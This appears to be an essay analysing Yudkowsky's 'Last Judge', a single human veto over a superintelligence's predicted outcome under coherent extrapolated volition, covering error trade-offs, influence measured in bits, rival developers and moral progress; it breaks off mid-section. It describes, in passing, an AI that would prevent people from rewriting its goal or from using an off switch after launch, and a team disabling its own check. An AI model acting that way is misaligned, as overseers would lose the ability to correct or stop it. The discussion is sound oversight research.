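# The Last Judge: a human veto over the outcome of coherent extrapolated volition

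## Coherent extrapolated volition and the proposal of a Last Judge

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what humanity would agree in wanting if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up farther together, and then act on the answer. The Last Judge is a possible safeguard for this plan, a single person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI starts work and can only let the plan proceed or cancel it. Both ideas come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay he wrote while a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

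Yudkowsky was arguing against a simpler plan, in which the AI's designers program in a few good moral principles. He thought any such set of principles would leave out most of what people care about. An AI instructed to protect human life, for example, might do so by taking away everyone's liberty. He also saw no reason why the people who happen to build the first superintelligence should have more say in the future than anyone else. So he wanted the AI to refer the question back to humanity. But he did not want it to act on what people ask for, because they often ask for things that turn out to be bad for them.

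### Volition and extrapolation

In the essay's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but a friend who wants to help him knows that it is in box B. Handing over box A would give Fred what he asked for but would hardly help him. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was. This doesn't settle what the friend should do. The friend might tell Fred, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

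Extrapolation is the procedure that leads from what a person decides now to what the person would want under better conditions. With the boxes the step is so small that nobody notices it. For larger questions the AI would need a detailed model of the person's mind, and would predict how the person's wishes change under four conditions:

- If people knew more, they would correct choices that rest on a mistake of fact, as Fred would with the boxes.
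- If they thought faster, they would find better means to their ends, like someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks and after another week's thought sees a much simpler way.
- If they were more the people they wished they were, they would drop some of their present desires, so that a Fred who wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become a man who hates nobody, would disown the wish to kill.
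- If they had grown up farther together, they would have gone on arguing with and influencing one another, which the AI has to predict too, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The AI would do this for all of humanity and act where the results agree. In a remark in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on a discussion site about rationality and AI, Yudkowsky explains that the word "coherent" limits the AI to acting on the parts that do cohere, and doesn't guarantee that the results will agree. The strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a mild and confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, settled preference of 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. The output is also more than a list of wishes. In *Re: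 Collective Volition*, a message to SL4, a mailing list on which he discussed the plan, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that the AI should ask what extrapolated humankind would decide, which he considered the more general question.

The designers, whom Yudkowsky calls the programmers, write only the first version of the procedure, the "initial dynamic", which may later replace itself. It could determine what method of extrapolation people would prefer, or what code humanity would want to run, and the result might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, or something that is not an AI. The designers therefore don't have to get everything right, as long as the first version is good enough to detect its own faults. Yudkowsky concedes that the choice of starting point could still matter a great deal, because different satisfactory versions might settle into different final ones. A Last Judge may therefore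 have to decide whether to approve a system that no designer wrote.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, as with Fred and box B, the person would readily agree once somebody explained. At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. Fred's change of heart about killing Steve is his example. At long distance, the person would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible". Yudkowsky supposes that our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. He thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them.

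### Why the launch would be irrevocable

Yudkowsky expected that the designers would at some point make their last decision and set the AI "irrevocably in motion". His reason is partly technical. An AI that can modify itself and that maximizes a fixed goal will not let anyone tamper with that goal. For example, an AI whose goal is to make as many smiling faces as possible ranks possible futures by the number of smiling faces in them. If people rewrote its goal, it would stop making faces, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the rewrite. An AI much more intelligent than its designers would presumably succeed.

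The reason is also partly ethical. Yudkowsky thinks that once CEV is running, the designers should have no special role, and that any steering by them would amount to taking over the world. In his view, they should not intervene even if they still can.

Yudkowsky gave the running system some means of correction. If humanity's extrapolated wishes are against having CEV at all, the AI replaces itself with something else or shuts down. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should suspend itself or call a programmer rather than guess. These provisions are sensible, but they depend on the extrapolation being roughly right, or at least failing in a way the AI can notice. If the extrapolation were wrong but had high confidence, the AI would conclude that humanity was content and keep running. He discusses this kind of failure in section 4.2 of the essay, where he asks what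 happens if the initial dynamic "works as designed, but not as planned" and harms people.

### The proposal

He answers that maybe the designers should look at the extrapolated outcome before they launch. He immediately doubts this, because any future with real moral progress would horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800. He then suggests that the designers could instead appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, as "the last safeguard of the human species". This person would peek at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0.

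He does not say in that passage what the digits mean. Elsewhere in the essay he mentions an off switch and a judge who must say yes before CEV can do anything, so silence does not count as approval. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article by Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, states that 1 lets the AI proceed and 0 stops it.

The original proposal is only a few sentences long, and most of them are hedged. Yudkowsky expected the theory of Friendly AI, his name for the unfinished theory of how to build an AI that reliably benefits people, to settle how much checking is enough. He thought, without being sure, that it would also settle whether the checking includes a Last Judge. He writes that the theory "might require" one, and that a Last Judge would be "nontrivial to set up safely". He adds that the problem deserves its own essay, which he may not have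 time to write. He commits himself only to the general rule that one should trust nothing until one has seen it work better than oneself.

The question-and-answer part of the same essay relies more heavily on the Last Judge. A correspondent, Christian Rovner, worries that a majority of extrapolated humanity might vote to coerce or disenfranchise a minority. Yudkowsky grants that CEV could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things", but replies that the Last Judge, or whatever other check the theory prescribes, comes first. In another answer he allows the designers to try more than one definition of what humanity wants, provided, among other conditions, that a Last Judge checks that the result makes sense. The essay therefore treats the judge as an optional extra in one place but as nearly the whole answer to a serious objection in another. Section 4.2 is the better guide to what he was proposing,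 because he discusses the check itself there. Even that section is not a settled design, since he revised part of the theory within two days of writing it, left both versions in the text, and warned that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

Yudkowsky also leaves open what the judge would see of the predicted outcome. He says "peek" but never describes the preview. He comes closest in a passage that imagines a future civilization letting babies develop in their own way, into minds quite unlike human adults. He invites the reader to volunteer as Last Judge, peek at the weeping parents and read the philosophical justifications, which suggests scenes from the future together with some text. But he also says that nobody can predict humanity exactly, if only because of quantum randomness, and that the AI would forecast abstract properties of the outcome across a range of possibilities. His example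 is a 99 percent confidence that between 78 and 82 percent of the population would agree on some proposition. A preview of that sort would be closer to a statistical forecast than to a view of anybody's life. The preview could also naturally be read as a written summary, which would be convenient but raises the question of who or what would write it.

### Two kinds of error

A judge who can only say yes or no can be wrong in two ways, by canceling a good outcome (a false alarm) or by approving a terrible one (a missed disaster). The example of the infants shows how alike the two can look to the judge, since the parents weep in both cases. Canceling is a false alarm if the philosophers of that future are right, and approving is a missed disaster if their justifications are clever nonsense.

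If the launch really is irrevocable, approving a disaster is a worse mistake than vetoing a good outcome, because after a veto somebody may get to try again. Yudkowsky says that until the launch, the designers can always say no and leave humanity no worse off than before. But he also believed that less careful people were on their way to building an AI that would kill everyone, and that faster computers were making this easier. If he was right, a judge who vetoes a good outcome may also remove humanity's protection against such an AI.

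Any judge has to trade missed disasters against false alarms. Someone who cancels at the first shock will miss few disasters but raise many false alarms. The tolerance and broad-mindedness that Yudkowsky asks for would tend to reduce false alarms and increase missed disasters, which fits his fear that a judge from the past might veto a better future. It is less clear that these traits would help anyone recognize a disaster.

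### Chronology

The essay's text dates from May 2004. Yudkowsky's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, announced it that June under its first title, *Collective Volition*.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, posted to the SL4 list on 31 August 2005, that he would not accept an extrapolation's result as good merely because a Last Judge had the final yes or no. He feared that "things are subtler than yea-or-nay". He suggested that humanity study the first result together, that the machine then extrapolate the wishes of the people who had studied it, and that this process repeat until successive results agreed for a few rounds. He offered the idea mainly for amusement and doubted it would ever have practical use.

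In a 2010 online comment, Yudkowsky looked favorably on giving a veto to the extrapolated wishes of his institute's donors. By the time of the Arbital article, he had come to think that the first advanced AI anyone builds should carry out some limited task, and that CEV might be the goal of a second one. The article still includes, as one possible approach, the idea of a single human who looks at the outcome and answers 1 or 0, but without the name "Last Judge".

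In a 2023 note in the LessWrong copy of the article, which was last updated on 19 August that year, Yudkowsky credits the researcher Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one method of combining people's extrapolated wishes. Under that method, a small minority who want to hurt others could gain enormous power. Cederborg published his own account of the flaw on 23 August. His critique of the Last Judge, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), followed on 22 November. In it he argues that a veto of this kind can fail, and that it leaves the question of what goal to give an AI as urgent as before. He is considering a veto held by an extrapolated judge, the improved version of a person that an extrapolation procedure predicts, whereas the Last Judge of the 2004 essay is a living human.

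## What the judge may decide

Yudkowsky considers what the designers may do if most of humanity turns out to be selfish even after extrapolation. His rule is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thinks the designers may never change a running CEV, because whoever changes it takes over the world. But he also thinks nobody can oblige them to run it, because every individual has the right to decline to do something or to halt work already begun. The designers could use this right by shutting the AI down themselves, by holding a team vote, or by delegating the decision to a Last Judge. The judge's power therefore comes from the designers, who cannot delegate a right to choose among outcomes because they don't have one.

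### Off switches and steering wheels

Yudkowsky imagines that 80 percent of extrapolated humanity might vote for a rule letting anyone who owns computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. If the judge found this rule in an otherwise wonderful future, the judge could not remove it, and could only let the whole future proceed, including the torture, or cancel all of it.

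Almost anyone would want to cut the one rule and keep the rest, but a judge who can cut this rule can also cut others, and there is no obvious place to stop. In the end the future would follow the judge's wishes instead of humanity's. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* later stated the ethic behind the ban, that it shouldn't matter who builds the AI if they do the job correctly. A veto fits this ethic imperfectly, because two judges may disagree about whether to use it. But they can only accept or reject the same world, whereas judges who could edit the outcome would produce different ones.

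A veto also selects a future, namely whatever happens if the AI does not start, but the judge doesn't get to specify what that future is. This holds only if the judge cannot bargain. A judge who can tell the designers "I'll say yes once you remove that rule" can influence what the AI does as well as whether it starts. The design in Yudkowsky's Arbital article prevents such bargaining by letting no information except the digit reach the programmers after a 0.

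In the same article he describes a related check, a vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. The vote is yes or no, with no option to correct details. He also excludes any thought that the fallback plan might suit the contributors better, so that they judge only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow. A Last Judge would need the same standard, because canceling an acceptable future in the hope of a nicer one would be choosing among outcomes.

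The veto also differs from an off switch that somebody keeps after the launch. The judge acts after the AI has computed its prediction but before it begins to carry it out. Someone with a switch after launch would have better evidence, since they could watch what happens to real people, but by then the AI might be able to prevent them from using it. Even if the switch worked, its holder could steer the outcome by threatening to use it whenever something displeased them. Yudkowsky relies instead on the running system's own means of correction, which depend on the same extrapolation that the judge was supposed to check.

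### Rights written in beforehand

The correspondent Christian Rovner was asking for something stronger than a veto. He was uncomfortable that the design did not rule out coercing minorities. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can find an inalienable right only in the minds of the people who believe in it. If most of extrapolated humanity does not believe in it, designers who write it in are imposing a minority's conviction on everyone else.

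He tests this with a thought experiment that recurs throughout the essay, asking what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would not want them to write in whatever they hold sacred, so he does not allow himself to do it either. He thinks designers can at most appoint a Last Judge with an off switch, because "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce". He adds that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. He expects the system that replaces the initial dynamic to include a bill of rights, possibly a permanent one, but he wants it to come from humanity's extrapolated wishes. He repeats the refusal in *What I Think, If Not Why*, listing libertarianism, socialism and making people happy among the things designers should keep out of the AI's values.

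A bill of rights and a veto fail in different ways. The bill applies to every outcome, before anyone knows what it will be, and stays in force after the launch, but it protects only what its drafters thought of. A judge can object to something terrible that nobody thought to forbid, but only if the judge notices it in the preview.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", argue for the fixed constraints that Yudkowsky rejects. Their AI's objective is competence, by which they mean solving the user's actual problem. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may pursue that objective. As in constrained optimization, the AI looks for the most competent answer that respects all the limits, and refuses if there is none. It doesn't weigh a lie against the good that the lie would do. They contrast this with a CEV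 system, which would tell a benevolent lie if it concluded that idealized humanity endorses it. Their AI would not tell that lie, whatever the extrapolation showed.

They anticipate being asked who chose these constraints. They grant that any defense comes from within a tradition, but argue that each constraint has a benchmark outside popular preference. They judge accuracy by whether a statement matches reality, honesty by whether it matches the AI's internal model, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably and impersonally.

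This answers part of Yudkowsky's argument, since an AI can check a fact against the world in a way that it can't check an inalienable right. I don't think it covers protection for minorities, though, because the rule about torturing beings on one's own computer could apply predictably and to everybody. Someone also has to decide that a lie stays forbidden even if all of humanity, fully informed, would want the AI to tell it. Yudkowsky did not want designers to make such decisions.

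Cederborg suggests a different built-in right in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). Under one version of his rule, the AI considers a preference about Steve only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The rule doesn't favor any particular way of life, so it is less open to the charge of imposing the designers' tastes. It would also discard a majority's wish to hurt Steve before there was an outcome for a judge to review.

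Yudkowsky's exchange with Rovner contains a possible reply. Rovner said he wanted the minority to have power only over themselves, and Yudkowsky answered that this would already commit the design to individual control. He was reluctant to start there because humanity could decide together to give everyone individual control, but could not return from individual control to a joint decision. This is a reason for caution about Cederborg's rule, but it gives Steve little protection if the joint decision is to hurt him and the judge fails to notice.

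### What silence means

In his answers to Rovner, Yudkowsky first describes a judge with an off switch, then a judge who has to say yes before anything happens. These powers differ if the judge dies, faints, or studies the preview for weeks without reaching a decision. An AI that needs a yes would never start, but one that starts unless somebody says no would go ahead, and the judge's silence would in effect approve the future of the human species.

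In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg points out that an off switch may fail to trigger because somebody implemented it badly. If the judge can only veto, every such failure lets the AI proceed. A broken connection stops the AI if it needs the judge's approval to proceed. The dangerous fault is then equipment that sends an approval the judge never gave, which is rarer.

Requiring a yes reduces missed disasters but increases false alarms. It fits Yudkowsky's general instruction that the initial dynamic should be conservative about "yes" and listen carefully for "no". But it also makes sabotage easier, because anyone could stop the launch by keeping the judge from answering, for instance by kidnapping them. The designers would also need a deadline or some other way to tell a judge who is still thinking from one who will never answer, and Yudkowsky doesn't mention one.

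### Counting influence in bits

Yudkowsky uses bits, the unit of information, to measure how much the designers steer. Choosing one of n equally likely options takes log2(n) bits, so a choice between two options takes 1 bit and a choice among eight takes 3.

If the judge rejects the first outcome, Yudkowsky would let the designers try again with a different starting point. They might extrapolate an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of only exceptionally nice people. He thinks they should have at least three tries, "three being the traditional number", which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. That figure is log2(3), about 1.58, and counts only which of the three outcomes goes ahead. If the judge may also reject all three, there are four possible results and the maximum is 2 bits.

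He says designers should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen solutions, which would amount to log2(16), or 4 bits. Designers who can pick from sixteen futures can hope for a feature that only about one future in sixteen has. He calls it gerrymandering when designers flip through satisfactory solutions to find one that suits them especially well. He also thinks a failed first try shows that the designers demanded too little of themselves and need to rethink their whole strategy. In the Arbital article he also warns against a dozen tries because the one that finally passes may just have better hidden flaws.

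The limit on tries keeps the judge's veto from becoming a way to choose the outcome. If a judge accepts only one kind of future in sixteen and has a single try, they will almost certainly cancel and get nothing they wanted. With unlimited tries, the same judge can keep saying no until the favored kind turns up, and so exert 4 bits of influence without editing anything. Yudkowsky doesn't say who would count the tries or whether a small repair to the code uses one up, so a team that wanted a fourth try could easily call it a bug fix.

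A single verdict carries a full bit only if yes and no are equally likely. Suppose that everyone expects the judge to say yes nine times in ten. A yes is then hardly news and carries log2(1/0.9), about 0.15 bits, while a no carries log2(1/0.1), about 3.32 bits. The average is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits.

If such a judge had three tries, each with the same odds, the total would be only about 0.52 bits, because the second and third tries would rarely happen. A judge who is certain to say yes contributes 0 bits, and there would be no point in asking. These numbers measure how far the verdict narrows down what will happen, not how much it matters, and a verdict that contributes 0.47 bits may well decide whether everyone lives.

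Yudkowsky also allows repeated attempts in a different situation, when people's extrapolated wishes fail to agree. One possible answer is that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense, and he insists that the AI must not force an agreement. But he thinks that it may try more than one plausible definition of what humanity "wants", although this is dangerous, under five conditions:

- The search looks only for a definition that produces agreement, and has no other aim.
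- It covers a small number of possibilities.
- It accepts a result that is good enough and does not look for the best one.
- The extrapolation itself does not force agreement where none exists.
- A Last Judge looks at the actual answer and checks that it makes sense.

His example is a search that varies how far the AI extrapolates and tries two orders of evaluation. If neither order works, the attempt fails. The first condition keeps the designers' tastes out, because the search depends on whether people agree, not on what they agree on. But the judge does look at what they agree on. If the search resumed after every veto, it would in effect be looking for agreement that the judge likes, which would break the first condition. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss this. The simplest solution would be for a veto to end the search and use up one of the designers' three tries.

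### Whether yes or no is too coarse

Goertzel objected that things are subtler than a yes or no, and he had a particular case in mind. In it, minds far more intelligent than ours tend to settle into one of a few stable value systems, and the same person could end up in different ones depending on their surroundings. The extrapolation might then select the value system that people reach most often, averaged over all plausible surroundings. If people reached three systems in 40, 35 and 25 percent of cases, the AI would act on the first, even though people would reach a different one 60 percent of the time.

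Goertzel is not at all comfortable with this, but it is hard to say whether a judge should cancel because of it, since the winning values might be perfectly decent. He considers letting the judge build a machine that divides the universe's resources among the value systems in proportion to their shares, which would require far more than one bit of input from the judge. But he acknowledges that perhaps none of the value systems wants such a division, or only the judge's own does, and the judge's may have a share of 3.2 percent.

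Yudkowsky told Rovner that one can refuse to participate but may not exert detailed control over the outcome, and this applies to the judge too. A judge who could choose among 1,024 ways of dividing the universe would have 10 bits of influence, more than six times what Yudkowsky allows the designers for three tries. He also wanted CEV to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and to wait for people's own decisions. An AI that imposed the 40 percent system would not do this, so the judge would have a good reason to cancel.

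I think this reply succeeds against the partition but leaves some of Goertzel's complaint standing.

If the judge returns a 0, the designers can't tell whether the reason was "this favors the most common values" or "everybody dies", so they have to guess which mistake to fix. Goertzel's own remedy is to have all of humanity study the results repeatedly, which would at least keep the power to give more than a yes or no out of one person's hands.

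### Whether a "no" leaves humanity no worse off

The case for the off switch assumes that a veto before launch leaves humanity no worse off. This is true in the narrow sense that a project that shuts down its AI has changed nothing, but Yudkowsky also expected careless rivals to destroy the world. He concedes that after several failed tries it might be better to go ahead, despite accusations of gerrymandering, than to give up and let humanity perish.

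Hibbard (2005) raised a version of this problem in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He asked what would prevent other people from creating a superintelligence by other means if the extrapolation failed and the AI therefore created none. The same question applies to a judge's veto. Hibbard expected well-funded competition from companies such as Google and Microsoft and from the US Department of Defense. He also thought that a political campaign to stop them would probably lose, because voters would benefit so much from smarter machines.

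Fear of rivals may also lead the designers to ignore a veto. Cederborg describes a sensible team whose check keeps stopping the launch. They conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the check is broken. Because they fear that a rival is about to launch something terrible, they start their own AI with the check disabled. Cederborg has an extrapolated judge in mind, but a team could overrule a living one for the same reason.

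How sure the judge should be before approving an outcome depends on what would happen after a veto. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, and that after a veto there is a 20 percent chance that somebody still reaches a good future before a rival kills everyone. If the worst approval can bring is extinction, the judge should approve any outcome that has more than a 20 percent chance of being good. If approval could instead bring a future as bad as the good one is good, worth −1, the threshold rises to 60 percent. If that future is worth −9, the threshold is 92 percent. So the danger from rivals is a strong argument for a lenient judge only if the disasters the judge might miss are not much worse than extinction.

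A veto can do harm even without rivals, because people die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, a 97 percent chance of doom is acceptable if success would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, roughly what people can expect anyway. The same arithmetic would also justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. But in many settings of his fuller models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, and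 a Last Judge would work during such a pause.

The premise would be safer if nobody else could launch either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the institute where Yudkowsky wrote the essay, propose an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until development can proceed safely. If the agreement held, the judge could say no without giving anyone else the lead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and they want to delay it until 2040. If the judge rejected the designers' first attempt, such a delay would give them some years to find out what was wrong with it.

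## Whether anyone should see the outcome before launch

Even with years to spare, the designers would have to decide whether anyone should look at the outcome at all. Yudkowsky no sooner suggests it than he asks whether the past should "have a veto over the future". His worry amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

- Moral views change, and those that people hold today probably include serious mistakes.
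- A future that corrects these mistakes will contain things that shock people today.
- A shocked judge will cancel.
- A judge with a veto will therefore tend to block moral progress.

He doesn't spell out the argument this way or treat it as decisive, and he adds that launching without anyone seeing the outcome first isn't trivial either.

### The past's veto

Most people accept that moral views change. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, notes that medieval Europeans considered it respectable entertainment to watch a torturer kill a political prisoner, and that Parisians still enjoyed burning cats in the sixteenth century. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, adds that it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society in history to avoid massive moral error. Yudkowsky's candidates for practices that may later look like crimes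 include sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages and buying mass-manufactured tools. His list suggests that people can be nearly certain that some of their moral views are wrong without knowing which ones.

He then imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Some abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone. Other viewers would be appalled that federal law had imposed on every state what they saw as a few whites' opinion about whether blacks were people. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. In the Arbital article he uses an older example, in which the ancient Greeks build a CEV, peek at the result and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat.

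Yudkowsky concludes from the American case that something about the future will horrify us, and that this is "guaranteed because things will get better". That is too strong, because many improvements shock nobody. An American of 1800 would presumably have welcomed antibiotics. Only a change in what people accept is likely to horrify anyone. If today's moral views contain serious mistakes, a good future will include some such changes, so somebody will very probably be horrified, but a particular judge might not be. By Yudkowsky's own account, most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a few would not have.

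The two-hundred-year gap in the example also matters. A viewer from 1800 who saw only 1810 would have found little to object to. Yudkowsky guesses that CEV would give humanity "emergency first aid" and leave people to make most of the future themselves, and he advises humanity to take things slowly. A preview of the first ten years might then be fairly tame, even if the thirty-second century would be unbearable to look at. But one of his examples of a possible shock is a future in which everyone is uploaded (their minds moved into computers) whether they like it or not, and an AI could do that in the first week.

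Hindsight is also a problem. We call the America of 2000 better than that of 1800 by the standards of 2000 or later, and almost any society will approve of the history that produced its own values. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky warns that not every change is an improvement. He imagines that people left alone for a thousand years might accidentally bliss themselves out while trying to modify their brains. Their descendants would presumably be content with the result. The American and Greek examples therefore show that horrified viewers can be wrong, but not how often they are.

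Finally, it is misleading to call the people the judge represents "the past." Unlike the Americans of 1800, who never had to live in 2000, the people alive at launch would live under whatever the AI does. An objection to forced uploading would therefore come from the people who would be uploaded.

### Telling progress from disaster

But if every good future would horrify the judge, horror would not be evidence of a disaster, and a preview with nothing shocking in it would be a bad sign, because it would mean that there had been no moral progress.

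The conclusion barely changes if the guarantee is only a strong tendency. Suppose the judge initially considers disaster and a good future equally likely, and would be shocked by every disaster and by 90 percent of good futures. Being shocked then raises the probability of disaster only to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 percent. A specific observation can be much stronger evidence. If nobody is alive in half of all disasters but in only one good future out of a thousand, then a preview without people raises the probability of disaster to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.001), or about 99.8 percent. The judge should therefore decide based on what the preview shows, giving little weight to the shock itself.

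Some outcomes are bad on almost any moral view. Bostrom thinks people can guess, without a superintelligence, that humanity's extrapolated wishes would be against everyone living in constant agony or a universe full of paperclips. A judge who canceled only outcomes like these would rarely obstruct progress.

In less blatant cases, the judge could ask how people came to hold the beliefs that seem shocking. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky looks for a description of moral progress that doesn't presuppose where it leads. His examples are changes that come from learning new facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. If an American in 1800 had asked why people in 2000 accept interracial marriage, part of the answer would have been that many of the American's own beliefs about race were false. A belief that people hold only because somebody edited their brains has no such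 history. The weakness of this test is that the judge would have to get the history from the AI whose extrapolation is in doubt, and might not be able to follow it.

The AI is also supposed to have taken people's revulsion into account already. Yudkowsky writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now", meaning that the extrapolation includes the part of a person that looks at an imagined outcome and says "Yuck". If everything works, improved versions of people have considered the outcome and most of them were not horrified. So a judge who is horrified either knows less than they do and is mistaken, or has found that the extrapolation never represented people properly, and the horror feels the same in both cases.

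A shocked judge might still let the launch go ahead. People often go along with things that repel them because they accept the reasons, as patients do with surgery, and the designers could tell the judge about the Americans of 1800 beforehand. But a judge who has learned that good futures are shocking might also approve one that is shocking because it is terrible. Bentham's Bulldog also describes a selection effect that supports the pessimists. People have already made the moral changes they minded least, so those that remain tend to be the ones they most oppose. If so, the judge would resist most strongly where the future had improved most.

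### The infants

None of these tests clearly settles Yudkowsky's case of the infants. He raises it while discussing a rival design, in which the AI gives each individual what that individual's own extrapolated wishes call for. He points out that a six-month-old baby has no plan to become a human adult, and that only its genes and its parents "have this idea". An AI that extrapolated the baby's mind alone might therefore lead it away from human development and turn it into a kind of super-infant.

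He rejects this design as a starting point, partly because it would decide the matter before anyone had thought it through. But extrapolated humanity might itself choose the same policy. He imagines the people of the thirty-second century saying that there are far stranger minds around than super-infants, and asking what right they have to judge the infants' choice. They might instead decide that every young mind must first grow up, so that a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there.

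Suppose the preview shows the first policy, with the parents weeping and the philosophers explaining why it is right. The strongest reason to cancel is that people living in that future are grieving, so a judge who sides with the parents is not forcing old standards on people who have happily outgrown them. In the American example, the horrified people are visitors from the past, and the inhabitants of 2000 are mostly content with what horrifies the visitors. The infants have also not agreed to anything in the ordinary sense, because the minds that might approve of the policy are the ones it creates. Yudkowsky thinks diverting the infants would be "following philosophy off a cliff".

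But grief among the inhabitants is weaker evidence against an outcome than it seems. Slaveholders grieved over abolition, and parents have wept over children who left the family's religion or married outside it. Yudkowsky can imagine that later generations will call him a bastard for thinking that a majority could overrule an infant's will. He doesn't expect the super-infants to happen, but he admits that he disbelieves in them "in exact proportion to how much I don't want it to happen". He says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

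The judge could still usefully find out why the parents weep and how the philosophers reached their conclusion. The parents may weep because the rest of humanity outvoted them, or they may approve of the policy and weep anyway, as parents do when a child leaves home. The philosophers may have discovered something about what infants experience, which would be a reason to defer to them. Or they may have merely taken a principle of individual rights to its limit, which Yudkowsky describes as one way people might get there. In that case the judge, who knows the principle as well as they do, is entitled to think they applied it badly.

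A judge who is sure that the policy is wrong can't remove it from the outcome. If the only question is whether the whole future is too horrible to allow, a judge who found the rest of it excellent should probably let it proceed. That would badly harm the parents, and also the infants if the philosophers are mistaken.

### The Greeks who refuse to look

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky also imagines Greeks who virtuously refuse to peek at the outcome because they know they would be tempted to interfere. Their code does something unforeseen when a superintelligence runs it, and their world becomes paperclips, which they could have prevented by looking once at the outcome.

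He describes this as a trade-off between safety and moral hazard, the temptation for those who see the outcome to replace humanity's extrapolated wishes with their own. Designers who look can catch errors and train the system better, but they can also override whatever they dislike, which would defeat the purpose of consulting humanity. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky feared this enough to hope that religious programmers would never discover that everyone ends up an atheist.

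A single judge reduces the temptation because the designers see only the digit. To make sure of this, Yudkowsky suggests in the Arbital article that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. But a judge who must die to cancel the launch has a powerful reason to decide that a disastrous outcome is moral progress.

Free information cannot make someone worse off on average if they use it well, since they can always ignore it. The case against looking therefore holds only if the judge would use the preview badly, or if other people would behave worse because somebody is going to look. We can use made-up numbers to illustrate how badly the judge would have to use it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the design contains a fault that would kill everyone. The judge would catch 90 percent of such faults, but would also cancel 30 percent of good outcomes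 out of shock. After a veto, the chance of a good future is 20 percent, as in the earlier example about rivals.

If nobody looks, the chance of a good future is 50 percent. If the judge looks, it is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.47.

The terms stand for good outcomes that the judge approves, good outcomes that the judge cancels but somebody later recovers, and faults that the judge catches in time for another attempt to succeed. So looking slightly lowers the chance of a good outcome. If shock made the judge cancel only 10 percent of good outcomes, that chance would rise to 55 percent. Looking breaks even when the judge cancels 22.5 percent of them.

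More generally, let p be the probability of a fault, c the share of faults the judge catches, f the share of good outcomes the judge cancels, and v the chance of a good future after a veto. Looking helps if

p × c × v > (1 − p) × f × (1 − v).

Someone who fears rivals, and so sets v low, has more reason to worry about a squeamish judge. But the formula counts every fault as extinction. Suppose instead that a fault brings a future worth −1 on the scale used earlier, as bad as the good one is good. With the original numbers, the expected value is then 0 if nobody looks and 0.42 if the judge does. A preview might reveal something worse than the Greeks' paperclips, and that possibility makes the case for looking much stronger.

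### Bostrom's ratification

Bostrom calls human review of an AI's plans before the AI carries them out "ratification". He lists it as a basic design choice, along with the AI's goals, its way of making decisions and its way of weighing evidence. In his example, the designers first build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and ask it what would happen if they ran a piece of code meant to implement CEV. He assumes for the sake of argument that they have built the oracle safely.

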